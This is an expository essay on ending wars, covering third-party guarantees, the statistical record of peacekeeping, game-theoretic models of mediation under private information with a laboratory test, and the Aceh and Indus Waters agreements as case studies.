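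A reversal this large is reason for caution, because the result depends so heavily on the controls. The sample is also not very varied, since 19 of the 48 ceasefires belong to the Arab–Israeli conflict. An earlier study by Suzanne Werner found the opposite, that third-party enforcement was associated with a higher risk of renewed war. Fortna reports that Werner thought this finding might be misleading, because outsiders tend to guarantee the most precarious ceasefires.

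In *Peace Time* (2004), Fortna finds that strong ceasefire agreements markedly lower the risk of another war, even though states usually put more effort into them where peace is hardest to keep. She lists demilitarized zones, commissions to resolve disputes, peacekeeping and outside guarantees among the terms that can help.

Former enemies can create a demilitarized zone or a joint commission without anyone promising to fight for them. These terms are hard to rank, however, because states often adopt several at once. The 1979 peace treaty between Egypt and Israel, for example, limited the forces each could keep near the border, and the two countries later accepted a multinational observer force. The United States also gave both large amounts of aid. If peace lasts under such a package, researchers can't tell from that which part was essential.

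### Soldiers or observers

Most peacekeepers could not defeat an army that decided to attack, so by the stricter definition of a guarantee, many of the missions in these samples were not guarantees. Their record is at least as much evidence about monitoring as about guarantees. The table shows Fortna's estimates by type of mission.

| Type of mission | Civil wars after 1989: change in risk of war | Wars between states: change in risk of war |
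|---|---|---|
| Unarmed observers | −81% | −85% |
| Lightly armed troops | −86% | −90% |
| Troops with a large civilian staff | −53% | No estimate |
| Enforcement missions | −43% | No estimate |

Enforcement missions rank last in the table, which is not what one would expect if peacekeeping worked mainly through the threat of force. But the estimates for civil wars rest on between seven and twelve missions of each type, and the one for observers depends on a single resumed war. Enforcement missions also went only to wars with at least three sides, which are harder to keep from resuming, so their low rank does not show that force is useless.

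After wars between states, unarmed observers kept the peace nearly as well as armed forces, and Fortna finds that the size of a mission made no measurable difference. A peacekeeping force in a buffer zone can get in an attacker's way, but it is usually much weaker than the armies on either side.

Fortna explains how observers can help a ceasefire hold without using force. A ceasefire depends on each side's threat to retaliate, so a stray patrol or an unauthorized shot can set off tit-for-tat retaliation and start a war that neither government wants. With observers present, a government can lodge a complaint instead of shooting back, without looking weak at home. The observers can then establish who fired first, which the victim may be unable to prove to others on its own. An aggressor that can't shift the blame may lose foreign aid or diplomatic support.

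Observers can also stop small clashes from growing by arranging for local commanders to pull their troops back. Fortna contrasts this with the border between China and Vietnam, which had no peacekeepers after the 1979 war. Skirmishes continued there and grew into fighting that killed about 3,000 people in the 1980s. She acknowledges that no one can know whether observers would have prevented this.

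A state that plans to attack again has more reason to refuse an intrusive observer mission, so consenting to one is a sign that a state intends to keep the peace. This is useful to its rival, but it complicates the statistics. If peaceful states are more willing to accept observers, some of the stability that follows would have existed anyway.

Findings differ on which mission personnel reduce the risk of renewed conflict. Caplan and Hoeffler find that UN police lower the risk, troops raise it, and observers have no effect. Compared with having none, the risk is 43 per cent lower with the average number of police (790) and 48 per cent higher with the average number of troops (5,340). Other research finds that more troops reduce the risk but other staff do not. The UN probably sends more soldiers to more dangerous places, which would make troops look harmful in any analysis that failed to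 measure the danger fully.

Missions may also work through conditional incentives, which fit neither category. Matanock and Lichtenheld suggest that interveners commonly offer political, economic and legal benefits on condition that the parties comply. A rebel leader may keep to an agreement to avoid losing a place in government, even if nobody threatens to fight him.

### Necessary or helpful

The statistics give good, though not conclusive, reason to think outside missions help. In *The Extraordinary Relationship between Peacekeeping and Peace* (2021), a review of the quantitative research, Walter, Lise Howard and Fortna conclude that peacekeeping has a large positive effect on how long peace lasts after civil wars. However, Caplan and Hoeffler point to work by Rudloff and Findley, and to an earlier analysis by Walter herself, that found little effect.

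The two estimates for the UN suggest that missions roughly halve the risk that a peace will fail. Cutting the yearly risk from 10 per cent to 5 per cent raises the chance that a peace will last ten years from 35 per cent to 60 per cent.

The claim that peacekeepers are always necessary is much harder to defend. Peace held in 43 of the 74 cases without peacekeepers in Fortna's civil-war sample. Many of these followed a clear victory, which leaves little need for a guarantor, but others did not. In the Chittagong Hill Tracts of Bangladesh, the fighting stopped in 1994. The rebels signed an accord with the government in 1997 and then handed in their weapons without peacekeepers present. The government was slow to carry out important parts of the accord, so the rebels had reason to doubt its promises, but they did not return to war.

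The case that a guarantor is necessary is weaker still for peace between states. Fortna writes that outside help is "not a necessary condition" for it. Even in civil wars, there are other ways to deal with the commitment problem. *Mediation Resources Peace Agreements* (2024), a literature review, lists external guarantees as one of four approaches that researchers have explored. The others are power-sharing, measures that signal commitment or leave a party worse off if it cheats, and broad reforms that protect the parties in several areas at once.

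Outside help is not sufficient either. Dwyer compares Angola in 1991 with Mozambique in 1992. In both countries the parties reached a comprehensive agreement and the UN agreed to verify that they disbanded their forces. Angola was back at war by October 1992, while peace in Mozambique lasted over twenty years.

Walter's claim could still be true of wars in which two organized armies must both disarm and neither can verify what the other is doing. Few wars fit that description closely, so an average over many different wars cannot show whether this narrower claim is true, especially since the data do not measure how vulnerable each side would have been if the other had cheated.

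The averages also leave out some of the parties that may have needed a guarantee most. Fortna's and Caplan and Hoeffler's samples begin after the fighting has stopped, so they exclude any rebel group that kept fighting because nobody would protect it. These studies can help show whether outsiders make peace last longer, but not how often the parties needed a guarantee before they would stop fighting.

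## How a mediator without power to enforce can prevent conflict

A guarantee does little to help rivals who would keep a deal but cannot agree on one because neither knows how strong the other is. Such private information is the first of Fearon's causes of war. A third party may be able to help such rivals without promising to fight for either side, as long as they are willing to tell it the truth.

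*Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) makes the strongest theoretical case for mediators without enforcement power. It compares an arbitrator, whose ruling binds both sides, with a mediator, who can only make proposals. In the paper's model, the best mediator prevents exactly as much war as the best arbitrator.

### Two sides of unknown strength

Two sides dispute a prize worth 1. Each is either strong or weak, and knows its own strength but not the other's. Both know that the chance of a side being strong is q. War destroys part of the prize and leaves θ (theta). If the two sides are equally strong, each expects half of what remains. If a strong side fights a weak one, the strong side expects a share p of what remains and the weak side expects the rest.

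Suppose that θ is 0.8, p is 0.75 and q is 0.4. The table shows what war is worth to each kind of side.

| | Against a weak side | Against a strong side | On average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong side | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.52 |
| Weak side | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.32 |

If each side knew the other's strength, neither would need to fight. Two equally strong sides would each prefer half the prize to the 0.4 of it they expect from war. A strong side would settle with a weak one for 0.6, leaving the weak side 0.4 instead of the 0.2 it would get from war.

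But a strong side that doesn't know how strong its opponent is expects 0.52 from war, which is more than an equal split would give it. If someone proposed an equal split in every dispute, every strong side would refuse, and war would follow in 64 per cent of cases. Asking the sides how strong they are does not solve the problem, because a weak side would gain by claiming to be strong.

### What an arbitrator can achieve

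Either side can refuse arbitration. If both accept, the arbitrator asks each in private whether it is strong or weak, and then rules.

The mediator has to meet two conditions. A strong side must expect at least 0.52, or it will choose war. A weak side must do at least as well by admitting its weakness as by bluffing. Meeting the first condition makes the second harder to meet, because whatever she offers to attract the strong also tempts the weak to pose as strong, and she cannot check what the sides tell her.

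A mediator without power to enforce a settlement can deter bluffing only by making it dangerous. When both sides claim to be strong, she sometimes gives up and lets them fight. A strong side gets a payoff of 0.4 from that war, but a weak side that bluffed gets 0.2, so the threat of war hurts bluffers most.

With the numbers above, the best arbitrator follows these rules:

- If both sides say they are weak, each gets half.
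- If one says it is strong and the other weak, the strong side gets 0.575 and the weak side 0.425.
- If both say they are strong, each gets half with probability 3/8, and with probability 5/8 the arbitrator quits and they fight.

A strong side then expects

0.6 × 0.575 + 0.4 × (3/8 × 0.5 + 5/8 × 0.4) = 0.52

which is just enough to make it take part. An honest weak side expects

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.425 = 0.47

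and a weak side that bluffs expects

0.6 × 0.575 + 0.4 × (3/8 × 0.5 + 5/8 × 0.2) = 0.47

so it has nothing to gain from lying. War breaks out only if both sides are strong, which happens in 16 per cent of disputes, and the arbitrator then quits. The overall chance of war is 10 per cent.

### How a mediator can do as well

A mediator cannot use the 0.575 split, because proposing it would reveal to the strong side that its opponent is weak. The strong side would then reject the split and attack, since war against a weak opponent is worth 0.6 to it.

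The mediator can get around this by varying her proposals. When one side is strong and the other weak, she proposes 0.6 for the strong side and 0.4 for the weak one three times in four, and an equal split the rest of the time. The strong side still gets 0.575 on average. When both sides are strong or both are weak, she does what the arbitrator would do.

A strong side accepts an equal split because it cannot tell whether its opponent is weak or strong. Out of 100 possible opponents, 60 are weak and 40 are strong, and the mediator proposes an equal split with 15 of each. When she proposes one, the opponent is therefore equally likely to be weak or strong. War is worth 0.6 against a weak opponent and 0.4 against a strong one, so its expected value is 0.5, which is no more than the side gets by accepting.

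The next table compares the chance of war under different procedures, using the formulas of Hörner and colleagues and the same numbers.

| Procedure | Chance of war |
|---|---|
| An equal split in every dispute | 64% |
| The best single split for every dispute | 40% |
| The best honest direct talks | 13.3% |
| The best mediator | 10% |
| The best arbitrator | 10% |

If the mediator doesn't ask either side about its strength, the best single split it can propose gives 0.6 to one side and 0.4 to the other. The first side always accepts, and the second accepts only if it is weak.

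In honest direct talks, the two sides tell each other how strong they are. A side that admits weakness to a strong opponent always gets a payoff of 0.4, while with a mediator it would average 0.425. Weak sides are therefore more tempted to bluff in direct talks. To deter bluffing, talks between two sides that both claim to be strong must collapse five times in six, compared with five times in eight under a mediator. Hörner and colleagues prove that direct talks do worse than mediation only when the talks are simple, and leave open whether much longer exchanges could do better.

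A mediator can improve on direct talks only if she hears each side alone and keeps what she learns secret until she makes her proposal. If she only chairs joint meetings, she cannot keep either side uncertain about what the other has told her. Shuttle diplomacy, in which a mediator travels between parties who do not meet, lets her keep that secrecy. Henry Kissinger made the practice famous in the Middle East in the early 1970s.

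With θ and p as above, a mediator's secrecy improves on honest direct talks only if the chance that a side is strong lies between a third and a half. If the chance is above a half, a strong side is so likely to face another that it will accept an equal split. If it is below a third, even the best arbitrator has to give a strong side its full 0.6 against a weak one, so there is no reason to hide that the other side is weak.

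When war is more destructive, a mediator can do better than direct talks wherever an equal split would fail. But she must also prevent a strong side from posing as weak, learning from an equal split that its opponent is weak, and then attacking. She therefore sometimes proposes unequal shares to two weak sides, so that the proposal reveals less about the opponent's strength.

Weak sides benefit most from the mediator's help. In the example, they expect a payoff of 0.47 with the mediator and 0.46 in the best direct talks, while strong sides expect 0.52 with her and about 0.527 without her. A side that knows it is strong might therefore prefer to talk directly. But because mediation reduces the reward for strength, it also gives states less reason to arm before they negotiate. *Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, 2020) reports that later work by Meirowitz and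 colleagues on the same model identifies this kind of mediation as the only institution that would not lead states to arm more.

### The mediator must be willing to walk away

If the mediator made the same proposals but never quit, a weak side that claimed to be strong would get half the prize from every strong opponent, for an overall expected payoff of 0.545. Being honest would still give it only 0.47, so weak sides would bluff and the mediator would learn nothing.

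The mediator has a commitment problem too, because her threat to quit is hard to carry out. If both sides have honestly told her that they are strong, she knows that each would rather take half than fight. A mediator who wants peace will be tempted to propose that split, but the parties will be honest with her only if they expect her to walk away five times in eight.

The mediator quits only when both sides claim to be strong, so when it quits, each side can infer that the other made that claim. They could still agree on an equal split by themselves. In the model they fight because each expects the other to, but real governments might make a last-minute deal. Weak sides that foresaw such a deal would have less to fear from claiming to be strong.

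Hörner and colleagues accept that a mediator who cannot commit to quitting may do no better than direct talks. An arbitrator without that commitment is even less useful, because there would be no scheme that all the parties would agree to enter.

Scholars disagree about how serious this limit is. *Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd 2003) argues that a mediator who wants to prevent conflict cannot credibly commit to causing one deliberately after learning enough to avoid it. Casella and colleagues reply that professional mediators have long-term reputations to protect. That is plausible for someone who handles many disputes and whose past conduct is known, but less so for a foreign minister trying to stop one war in a neighboring country, who may never mediate again and would take much of the blame if the talks collapsed.

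### What the sides are hiding

A mediator can help in this model because a strong side's prospects in war depend on whether its opponent is also strong, which is the opponent's secret. The strong side accepts half the prize because war would go badly if the opponent turned out to be strong too.

Suppose both sides know who would probably win a war, but each hides how much it would suffer from the fighting. If A learns that its opponent has a high tolerance for casualties, it knows that a low offer may lead to war, but its own payoff from that war stays the same. Hiding the opponent's tolerance therefore cannot persuade A to accept an offer it would otherwise refuse. Fey and Ramsay studied this case in *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?* (2010) and found that a mediator who shuttles between the parties does no better than direct talks.

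A mediator is more likely to be useful when a dispute depends on hidden weapons or the quality of an army than when it depends on how much harm each government can tolerate, though many disputes involve both.

### Settlements that rest on a secret

The model ends when both sides accept a proposal, so neither side can cheat afterwards, grow stronger or change its mind. Hörner and colleagues' claim that a good mediator makes enforcement power redundant is therefore about reaching a settlement, not about stopping a side from breaking it later.

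In the example, a strong side accepts an equal split with a weak one in 12 per cent of disputes. If the strong side later learns of the other's weakness, perhaps from a spy or a defector, it will see that war is worth 0.6 and the settlement only 0.5. An arbitrator whose rulings stay binding would not have this problem. A mediator's settlement would last only if the weakness stayed secret or the weak side had time to become stronger.

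The risk does not have to be large to cancel the mediator's advantage. Suppose that strong sides attack whenever they discover the secret. If they discover it in more than about 28 per cent of these cases, mediation leads to more wars than honest direct talks, which leave no secret to discover. This calculation ignores how the parties would change their behaviour if they expected a leak, but that expectation would probably make strong sides less willing to accept equal splits.

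A mediator of this kind also does not help with the problem Walter describes, that disarming leaves a rebel army weak. Both sides know this in advance, so the mediator has nothing to conceal.

### A laboratory test

Casella and colleagues tested the model on 144 people, most of them students at Columbia University and Barnard College. In each round, the computer paired players at random and privately told each player whether he or she was strong or weak. The pair had to divide 100 points. Conflict reduced the prize to 70 points. Players of equal strength shared it, while a strong player matched with a weak one took all of it.

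The players played several versions of the game. In direct talks, each player sent the other a message about their own strength, then either demanded 30, 50 or 70 points or walked out. In another, they sent their messages confidentially to a computer that followed the best mediator's rules, which stayed on a screen throughout. In a third, one of the players acted as mediator. Players had an even chance of being strong in half of the sessions and a one-in-three chance in the other half.

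When each player had an even chance of being strong, the computer sometimes proposed an equal split to a strong and a weak player, so a strong player offered 50 could not tell whether its opponent was strong or weak. When the chance was one in three, the best rules hid nothing from an honest strong player. The computer instead deterred bluffing by quitting more often, including every time both players claimed to be strong.

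| | Direct talks | Human mediator | Computer mediator | Theory's best for the computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Even chance of being strong** | | | | |
| Weak players who admitted it | 31% | 38% | 57% | 100% |
| Pairs that avoided conflict | 57% | 50% | 55% | 87.5% |
| **One-in-three chance** | | | | |
| Weak players who admitted it | 30% | 49% | 64% | 100% |
| Pairs that avoided conflict | 49% | 40% | 46% | 77.8% |

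Confidentiality made weak players about twice as honest, as the theory predicts. But it did not produce more peace. The small differences between direct talks and the computer mediator could easily be due to chance.

One reason is that over a third of weak players still did not admit their weakness to the computer, so it quit more often than it would have with honest players. Another is that strong players often turned down an equal split. When players had an even chance of being strong, strong players who had been honest refused more than a third of the equal splits the computer proposed.

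The strong sides had good reason to refuse, because the mediator's best plan offers them only just enough to accept. In the earlier example, a strong side offered half has even odds of facing a weak opponent, so accepting and fighting are worth the same to it. If one weak side in ten claims to be strong, the opponent is weak about 51 per cent of the time, war is worth slightly more than half, and the strong side should refuse. Casella and colleagues prove that any amount of lying gives strong sides reason to refuse whenever the best plan conceals a weak side's weakness from a strong one.

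Even complete honesty might not be enough to prevent conflict. If a strong side expects strong opponents to refuse an equal split, its own acceptance matters only against a weak opponent, which it would rather fight. So strong sides may all refuse because each expects the others to.

Players were more peaceful than this reasoning implies, since strong players accepted nearly 60 per cent of equal splits. Most mistakes reduced the player's own payoff very little, but together they led to a lot of conflict. When players had an even chance of being strong, 93 per cent lost less than 5 per cent of their best possible payoff through their choices as strong players, and 64 per cent lost that little through their choices as weak players.

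Mediation did no better in the sessions where the computer had nothing to hide from honest strong players, so the difficulty of concealing weakness cannot be the whole explanation. In those sessions, many strong players claimed to be weak or sent no message, then refused the computer's proposal. They lost nothing by doing this because they could expect the same payoff from fighting as from being honest.

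A mediator could allow for some dishonesty. In the earlier example, she could propose an equal split to unequal sides one time in five instead of one in four, and quit two times in three when both sides claim to be strong. If both sides were honest, the chance of war would rise from 10 per cent to about 10.7 per cent. In return, strong sides would still have reason to accept equal splits if up to a sixth of the weak ones bluffed. Casella and colleagues suggest testing a plan that tolerates more dishonesty, which might work better in practice than the plan that is best in theory.

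The human mediators had no plan that the players knew in advance, and they were reluctant to quit. They earned 60 points if both players accepted their proposal, 20 if either refused, and 40 for quitting. When each player had an even chance of being strong, the mediators quit in 36 per cent of the cases in which both players claimed strength, but the best plan required them to quit in 50 per cent. The mediators were untrained students who met new players each round and could not build a reputation, so a professional might do better. Governments also have more time and better advice than the players had, though they often know less about the rules the mediator follows.

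The experiment is therefore good evidence that people tell a confidential mediator more of the truth, but it also suggests that this may not be enough to prevent conflict. In a different experiment by Blume, Lai and Lim, only one player had a secret, and mediation increased honesty and moderately improved payoffs. A mediator's plan may be less likely to fail when the problem is simpler.

### Whether a mediator should take sides

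The mediator in these models is neutral and knows only what the parties tell her. Many people think real mediators should be neutral too. Alexander Haig, the American secretary of state who tried to prevent the Falklands War in 1982, believed that an honest broker had to be neutral, although he admitted that he sympathized with the British.

Haig sent an envoy to warn Argentina's leader, General Galtieri, that Britain would fight for the islands unless the two countries reached a settlement. The warning was true, but Galtieri replied, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." Kydd contrasts this with Kosovo in 1999, when Russian officials told the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milošević, to take the threat of a NATO ground attack seriously. He accepted NATO's terms. Kydd argues that Milošević could believe the Russians because they were on his side.

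The argument applies even to a mediator who favours neither side. Suppose a government can secure peace by conceding 20, and the mediator would lose 30 in a war. She knows from her own sources whether the chance that the other side will fight is 90 per cent or 10 per cent. If the government concedes only when she warns it of war, she will always warn it, because a warning spares her an expected loss of 27 when the chance is 90 per cent and 3 when it is 10 per cent, and she loses nothing from the concession. The government knows this, so it learns nothing from her warning.

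Now suppose the mediator minds the concession half as much as the government does, so that it costs her 10. She will give a warning when the risk is 90 per cent, because her expected loss from conflict is 27, but not when the risk is 10 per cent, so the government can believe her. Too much bias would destroy her credibility again. If the concession cost her 40, for example, she would never admit that it was necessary.

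Kydd reaches a different conclusion from Hörner and colleagues partly because their mediators do different jobs. Kydd's mediator passes on what she has learned from intelligence services or other outsiders, and the parties have to believe her. The neutral mediator in Hörner and colleagues' *Mediation and Peace* learns what she knows from the parties and tries to keep some of it hidden. Kydd doubts that a mediator can do this, since a side that would bluff to its enemy would also bluff to her. The neutral mediator's threat to quit is meant to prevent such bluffing, so the disagreement is about whether the parties would believe the threat.

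Evidence from past conflicts gives Kydd some support. He cites a study by Patrick Regan in which conflicts lasted longer after neutral interventions than after biased ones, though a biased outsider may also shorten a war by helping one side win. He also cites Christopher Gelpi's study of international crises from 1918 to 1988, in which states challenging the status quo did worse when the mediator was their ally. These states may have trusted their ally's advice, as Kydd's theory suggests, or they may have feared losing its support. Serbia had both reasons to follow Russia's advice, though Kydd notes that another scholar doubts Russia was still on Milošević's side by then.

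Bias may matter less when the mediator's job is to gather private information. Kim and Lee (2024), in *Biased Mediation*, find that parties with important private information will accept a biased mediator if the bias is not too great, and that she can then be as good at preventing war as a neutral one. She gives the side she favours a larger share of the prize and the other side a better chance of a peaceful settlement, so both have a reason to take part.

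Salamanca (2022), in *Biased Mediators in Conflict Resolution*, concludes that the best way to mediate is the same whatever the mediator's bias, provided the parties' interests do not conflict too much and they have little temptation to lie. Otherwise, the best way depends on which side the mediator favours.

Both results concern a mediator whose preferences the parties know. In practice, the parties may have to guess how biased the mediator is, and she may have several interests at once. *Nested insider-partial mediator*, a case study of South Korea's role in the 2017–2018 crisis between the United States and North Korea, argues that a mediator deeply involved in a conflict can still help calm it. Washington had reason to believe South Korea because it was an American ally. But South Korea was also in range of North Korea's artillery, which gave it a strong motive to make a deal look more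 promising than it was.

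## How deals brokered by mediators without force have lasted or failed

In models of mediation, the dispute ends when both sides accept a proposal, but real rivals then have to keep the deal, often for decades and after the mediator has left. Kane (2019), in *Peace Agreement Provisions and the Durability of Peace*, cites a count of 216 peace agreements from 1975 to 2011, most of them meant to end civil wars. Only 58 per cent of the agreements stopped the violence for at least five years.

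### What can keep a deal alive after signing

A deal that nobody has promised to enforce lasts only while each side prefers it to what it could get by cheating. One way to maintain that preference is to leave both sides some means of defending themselves. Kane reports that Hartzell and Hoddie studied 38 civil-war settlements and found that peace lasted longer when the sides divided military power or when groups controlled their own territory. Sharing seats in the central government made no measurable difference. They reason that a government can do less harm to people who control some of its soldiers or land. But their category of military power-sharing also includes disarmament programmes, which take defences away, so the result only partly supports leaving each side a means of defence.

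The parties can also exchange concessions in stages, so that neither gets far ahead of the other, but stages alone are not enough. Suppose a deal has four stages, and in each one both sides give up something worth 1 to themselves and 3 to the other side. A side that withholds its fourth concession keeps 1, and there is no fifth stage for the other side to cancel. If both foresee this, neither will carry out the fourth stage. The third stage then becomes the last, and the same reasoning applies to it and to each earlier stage. The parties therefore need some benefit that continues after the final stage and that a cheater would lose, such as trade or a share of oil revenue. In this example, that benefit must be worth more than 1.

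Neutral monitors can detect cheating sooner and tell donors, allies and voters who broke the deal. Publicity has little effect on a cheater who needs nothing from these groups. Many accusations of cheating are really disagreements about what the text requires, and a dispute procedure helps with these. Once an expert whom both sides accepted has ruled, a side that carries on as before can no longer claim to have misread the text. The procedure also gives the victim an alternative to retaliating.

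Aid tied to compliance makes keeping the deal more valuable. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma used earlier, the two sides keep the deal only if their discount factor, δ, is at least 0.5. If a donor pays each side 1 for every year in which it complies, the threshold falls to 0.25. Two sides with a δ of 0.4 would then keep a deal they would otherwise break. But if the donor unexpectedly stops paying, the threshold goes back to 0.5 and cheating becomes worthwhile for them again.

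A mediator who stays after the deal is signed can keep such payments coming, settle disputes and help the parties revise terms that no longer suit them, but many do not stay. The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue's *It ain't over 'til it's over* reports a common criticism that mediators secure a deal and then leave others to carry it out.

### When the mediator's influence fades

The political scientist Kyle Beardsley argues in *Agreement without peace?* (2008) that many mediated agreements weaken as the aid example suggests. Mediation helps the two sides find terms that both accept, but it can also give them artificial reasons to accept. Once the mediator's influence wanes and the sides' demands change, the agreement may be less durable than one they would have reached by themselves. Beardsley tested this argument on international crises from 1918 to 2001.

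His book *The Mediation Dilemma* (2011) develops the argument with two sets of data. It finds that mediation helps keep a conflict quiet for about four and a half years, after which the benefit is gone. In one comparison, 34 per cent of mediated conflicts relapsed, against 21 per cent of unmediated ones. Signing an agreement did not seem to help much either, since 52 per cent of crises that ended in an agreement recurred, compared with 50 per cent of those that ended without one.

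Raw percentages like these may reflect which conflicts attract mediators. Beardsley had made this point in his doctoral thesis, *Politics by Means Other than War* (2006), which found that mediation tends to occur either when a dispute is manageable enough to make success likely or when a party wants talks for devious reasons, such as stalling. The manageable disputes would make mediators look more effective than they are, and the insincere talks would make them look less effective.

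The argument applies most strongly to mediators who use threats and rewards to push the sides towards an agreement. Researchers call this style manipulation, as distinct from formulation, in which the mediator proposes terms, and facilitation, in which the mediator mainly helps the sides communicate. *Mediation Style and Crisis Outcomes* (Beardsley, Biswas and colleagues, 2006) found that manipulation did the most to produce formal agreements, while facilitation did the most to reduce tension in the longer run.

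In *Sticks and carrots for peace* (2021), Constantin Ruhe and Iris Volg reanalysed the evidence on crises between states and reached nearly the opposite conclusion about leverage. Peace was more stable after crises with manipulative mediation than after crises without any mediation, although the difference shrank and was no longer statistically significant after several years. Lighter mediation had no measurable connection with stability. Beardsley replied in *Clarifying the mediation dilemma* (2021), where he accepted that lighter mediation does less for stability than he had first found but maintained that almost all of his original conclusions still held.

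Part of their disagreement is about what to measure. Beardsley looks at how the risk of relapse changes over time among conflicts that are still quiet, while Ruhe and Volg look at how many have stayed quiet since the beginning. The two measures can give opposite results. Suppose that 50 of 100 pairs of rivals are fragile and the other 50 never relapse. Within four years, 40 of the fragile pairs relapse without mediation, but only 10 do with it. In both cases, half of the remaining fragile pairs relapse later. Mediation then raises the later relapse rate from 5 of 60 quiet pairs to 20 of 90, but it also raises the number of pairs that never relapse from 55 to 70.

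| | Without mediation | With mediation |
|---|---|---|
| Relapse in the first four years | 40 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Relapse later | 5 of the remaining 60 (8%) | 20 of the remaining 90 (22%) |
| Relapse in total | 45 of 100 | 30 of 100 |

After the fourth year, mediated pairs are nearly three times as likely to relapse as unmediated pairs, even though mediation has prevented 15 relapses and caused none. The later risk is higher because mediation kept fragile pairs at peace that would otherwise have relapsed earlier. A rising risk is therefore weak evidence that mediators leave rivals worse off. There is better evidence that the benefit of leverage fades, because both analyses found this fading.

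In *Using the Right Tool for the Job* (2013), Beardsley recommends that mediators use leverage mainly to stop mass killing, and lighter methods where a lasting peace is the more pressing concern. His example of leverage used well is Bosnia in 1995, where the American envoy Richard Holbrooke pushed through the Dayton Accords while NATO was bombing Serb positions. The killing stopped, although Beardsley saw a real risk of renewed conflict there 18 years later. His cautionary example is Rwanda, where outsiders pressed hard for the Arusha Accords but lost interest once the parties had signed.

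### Mediators who stay

Beardsley attributes the danger to the loss of leverage over time, so a mediator who stayed might avoid it. However, Chen and Beardsley found that only about 40 per cent of the third parties that had tried to manage a conflict during the war stayed involved afterwards. Their study, *Once and Future Peacemakers*, used data from 1993 to 2011 on 22 African countries after civil wars. It followed 179 states, organizations and individuals that might plausibly have helped, for up to two years after each period of fighting.

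Chen and Beardsley found that outsiders that had helped make peace during a war were more likely than others to help after it. Neighbouring states, which suffer from refugees and cross-border fighting, were also more likely to help. International and non-governmental organizations were no more reliable than states, contrary to what the researchers had expected. Earlier peacemaking made less difference to whether neighbours got involved afterwards than it did for other outsiders. Chen and Beardsley suggest that former enemies may come to resent an outsider with too strong an interest in the result.

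Chen and Beardsley show who stays involved after a deal, but they leave open whether staying makes peace last. Continued involvement could preserve the reasons for keeping the peace and give early warning of trouble, or it could delay the time when the parties can manage without help. Two studies they cite find that mediation and peacekeeping work better together, with more durable settlements and less violence. This supports the idea that follow-up matters, but many of those who followed up were peacekeepers, whose record raises the selection problems discussed earlier.

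### Aceh

In 1976, the Free Aceh Movement (GAM) began fighting for the independence of Aceh, a province at the northern tip of Sumatra. It made peace with the Indonesian government in Helsinki in August 2005. The mediator was Martti Ahtisaari, a former president of Finland who ran a private organization, the Crisis Management Initiative. Beardsley notes that Ahtisaari had no means of rewarding or punishing either side.

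An earlier ceasefire agreement between the two sides, signed in December 2002, lasted five months. The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, then called the Henry Dunant Centre, had mediated it.

| | Agreement of 2002 | Agreement of 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Political terms | Mostly left to later talks | Self-government, local political parties, 70 per cent of revenue from Aceh's natural resources |
| Monitors | About 150, two-thirds of them from the two sides | More than 200, all foreign and unarmed |
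| Rebel weapons | To go into storage at agreed sites | 840 to be handed over and destroyed in four stages |
| Government forces | To take up a defensive posture | Reinforcements from other provinces to leave in four matching stages |
| Result | Martial law and a new offensive in May 2003 | No return to war |

The failed agreement had both private mediation and monitors, so these were not enough by themselves. One difference in 2005 was that each side's concessions were easy to count. Between September and December, GAM handed over weapons in four rounds while the government withdrew more than 30,000 soldiers and police. Monitors from the European Union, Norway, Switzerland and five South-East Asian countries destroyed the weapons and checked that the troops had left. The two sides sometimes disagreed about which weapons counted. The head of the monitoring mission could give a binding ruling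 on such disputes, and Ahtisaari's organization had the last word if that failed, but neither could force the Indonesian army to comply.

The stages explain how the two sides kept to the deal through the autumn, but not why the government kept to it afterwards, when it still had about 14,700 soldiers and 9,100 police in the province and GAM had disbanded its army. As in El Salvador, the rebels gave up their main defence with no third party to protect them.

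GAM may have accepted this because it had little to gain by fighting on. In the earlier example, the rebels had a 50 per cent chance of winning while armed and refused to disarm. If their chance had fallen to 15 per cent, fighting on would have been worth only $50 to them, and the government could have compensated them with half of one year's $100. Indonesia's offensive after May 2003 had weakened GAM badly. In December 2004, the Indian Ocean tsunami killed about 170,000 people in the province and brought in foreign donors, soldiers and journalists. Beardsley argues that the army's gains and the tsunami created the momentum that Ahtisaari used.

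The political terms gave GAM a continuing reason to keep the peace. A former GAM leader, Irwandi Yusuf, won the election for governor in December 2006, and the last monitors left a few days later. From then on, GAM's leaders risked losing offices and budgets if fighting resumed, and the government had less reason to attack people who no longer demanded independence.

The political terms, the military balance, the monitors and international attention all changed between the two Aceh agreements, so it is impossible to tell from this case alone which change mattered most. The case shows that an organized rebel force can disarm and survive without a third-party guarantee, but it is weaker evidence about rebels who still have a good chance of winning.

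### The Indus Waters Treaty

Much of Pakistan's farmland depends on rivers that reach it through India or Indian-administered Kashmir. In April 1948, months after the two countries became independent, Indian officials shut off water to canals in Pakistan. The World Bank offered to help in the early 1950s and brokered a treaty that both governments signed in 1960.

The Bank's main idea was to divide the rivers so that the two countries would not have to manage them together. India got the three eastern rivers and Pakistan got the three western ones, which carry about 80 per cent of the water. India may still use the western rivers in limited ways, including for hydroelectric dams. Pakistan first needed new canals to replace the water from the eastern rivers, so India agreed to keep supplying some of that water for ten years and to pay Pakistan about £62 million in annual instalments. The Bank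 and a group of foreign governments put together a development fund of roughly $900 million.

The World Bank signed the Indus Waters Treaty between India and Pakistan only for certain duties, such as helping to appoint experts and judges, and did not promise to punish violations. Even so, the treaty survived the wars of 1965, 1971 and 1999, and India kept paying its instalments during the 1965 war.

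The Indus Waters Treaty, which the World Bank brokered between India and Pakistan in 1960, set up a commission with one engineer from each country to exchange river data and arrange inspections. If the commissioners could not agree, either side could take a technical question to a neutral expert or a legal one to a court of arbitration. In 2007 an expert approved most of India's design for the Baglihar dam but required some changes. In 2013 a court allowed India to divert water for its Kishanganga power plant, provided that it left a minimum flow in the river. Both governments let the rulings stand, though neither got everything it wanted.

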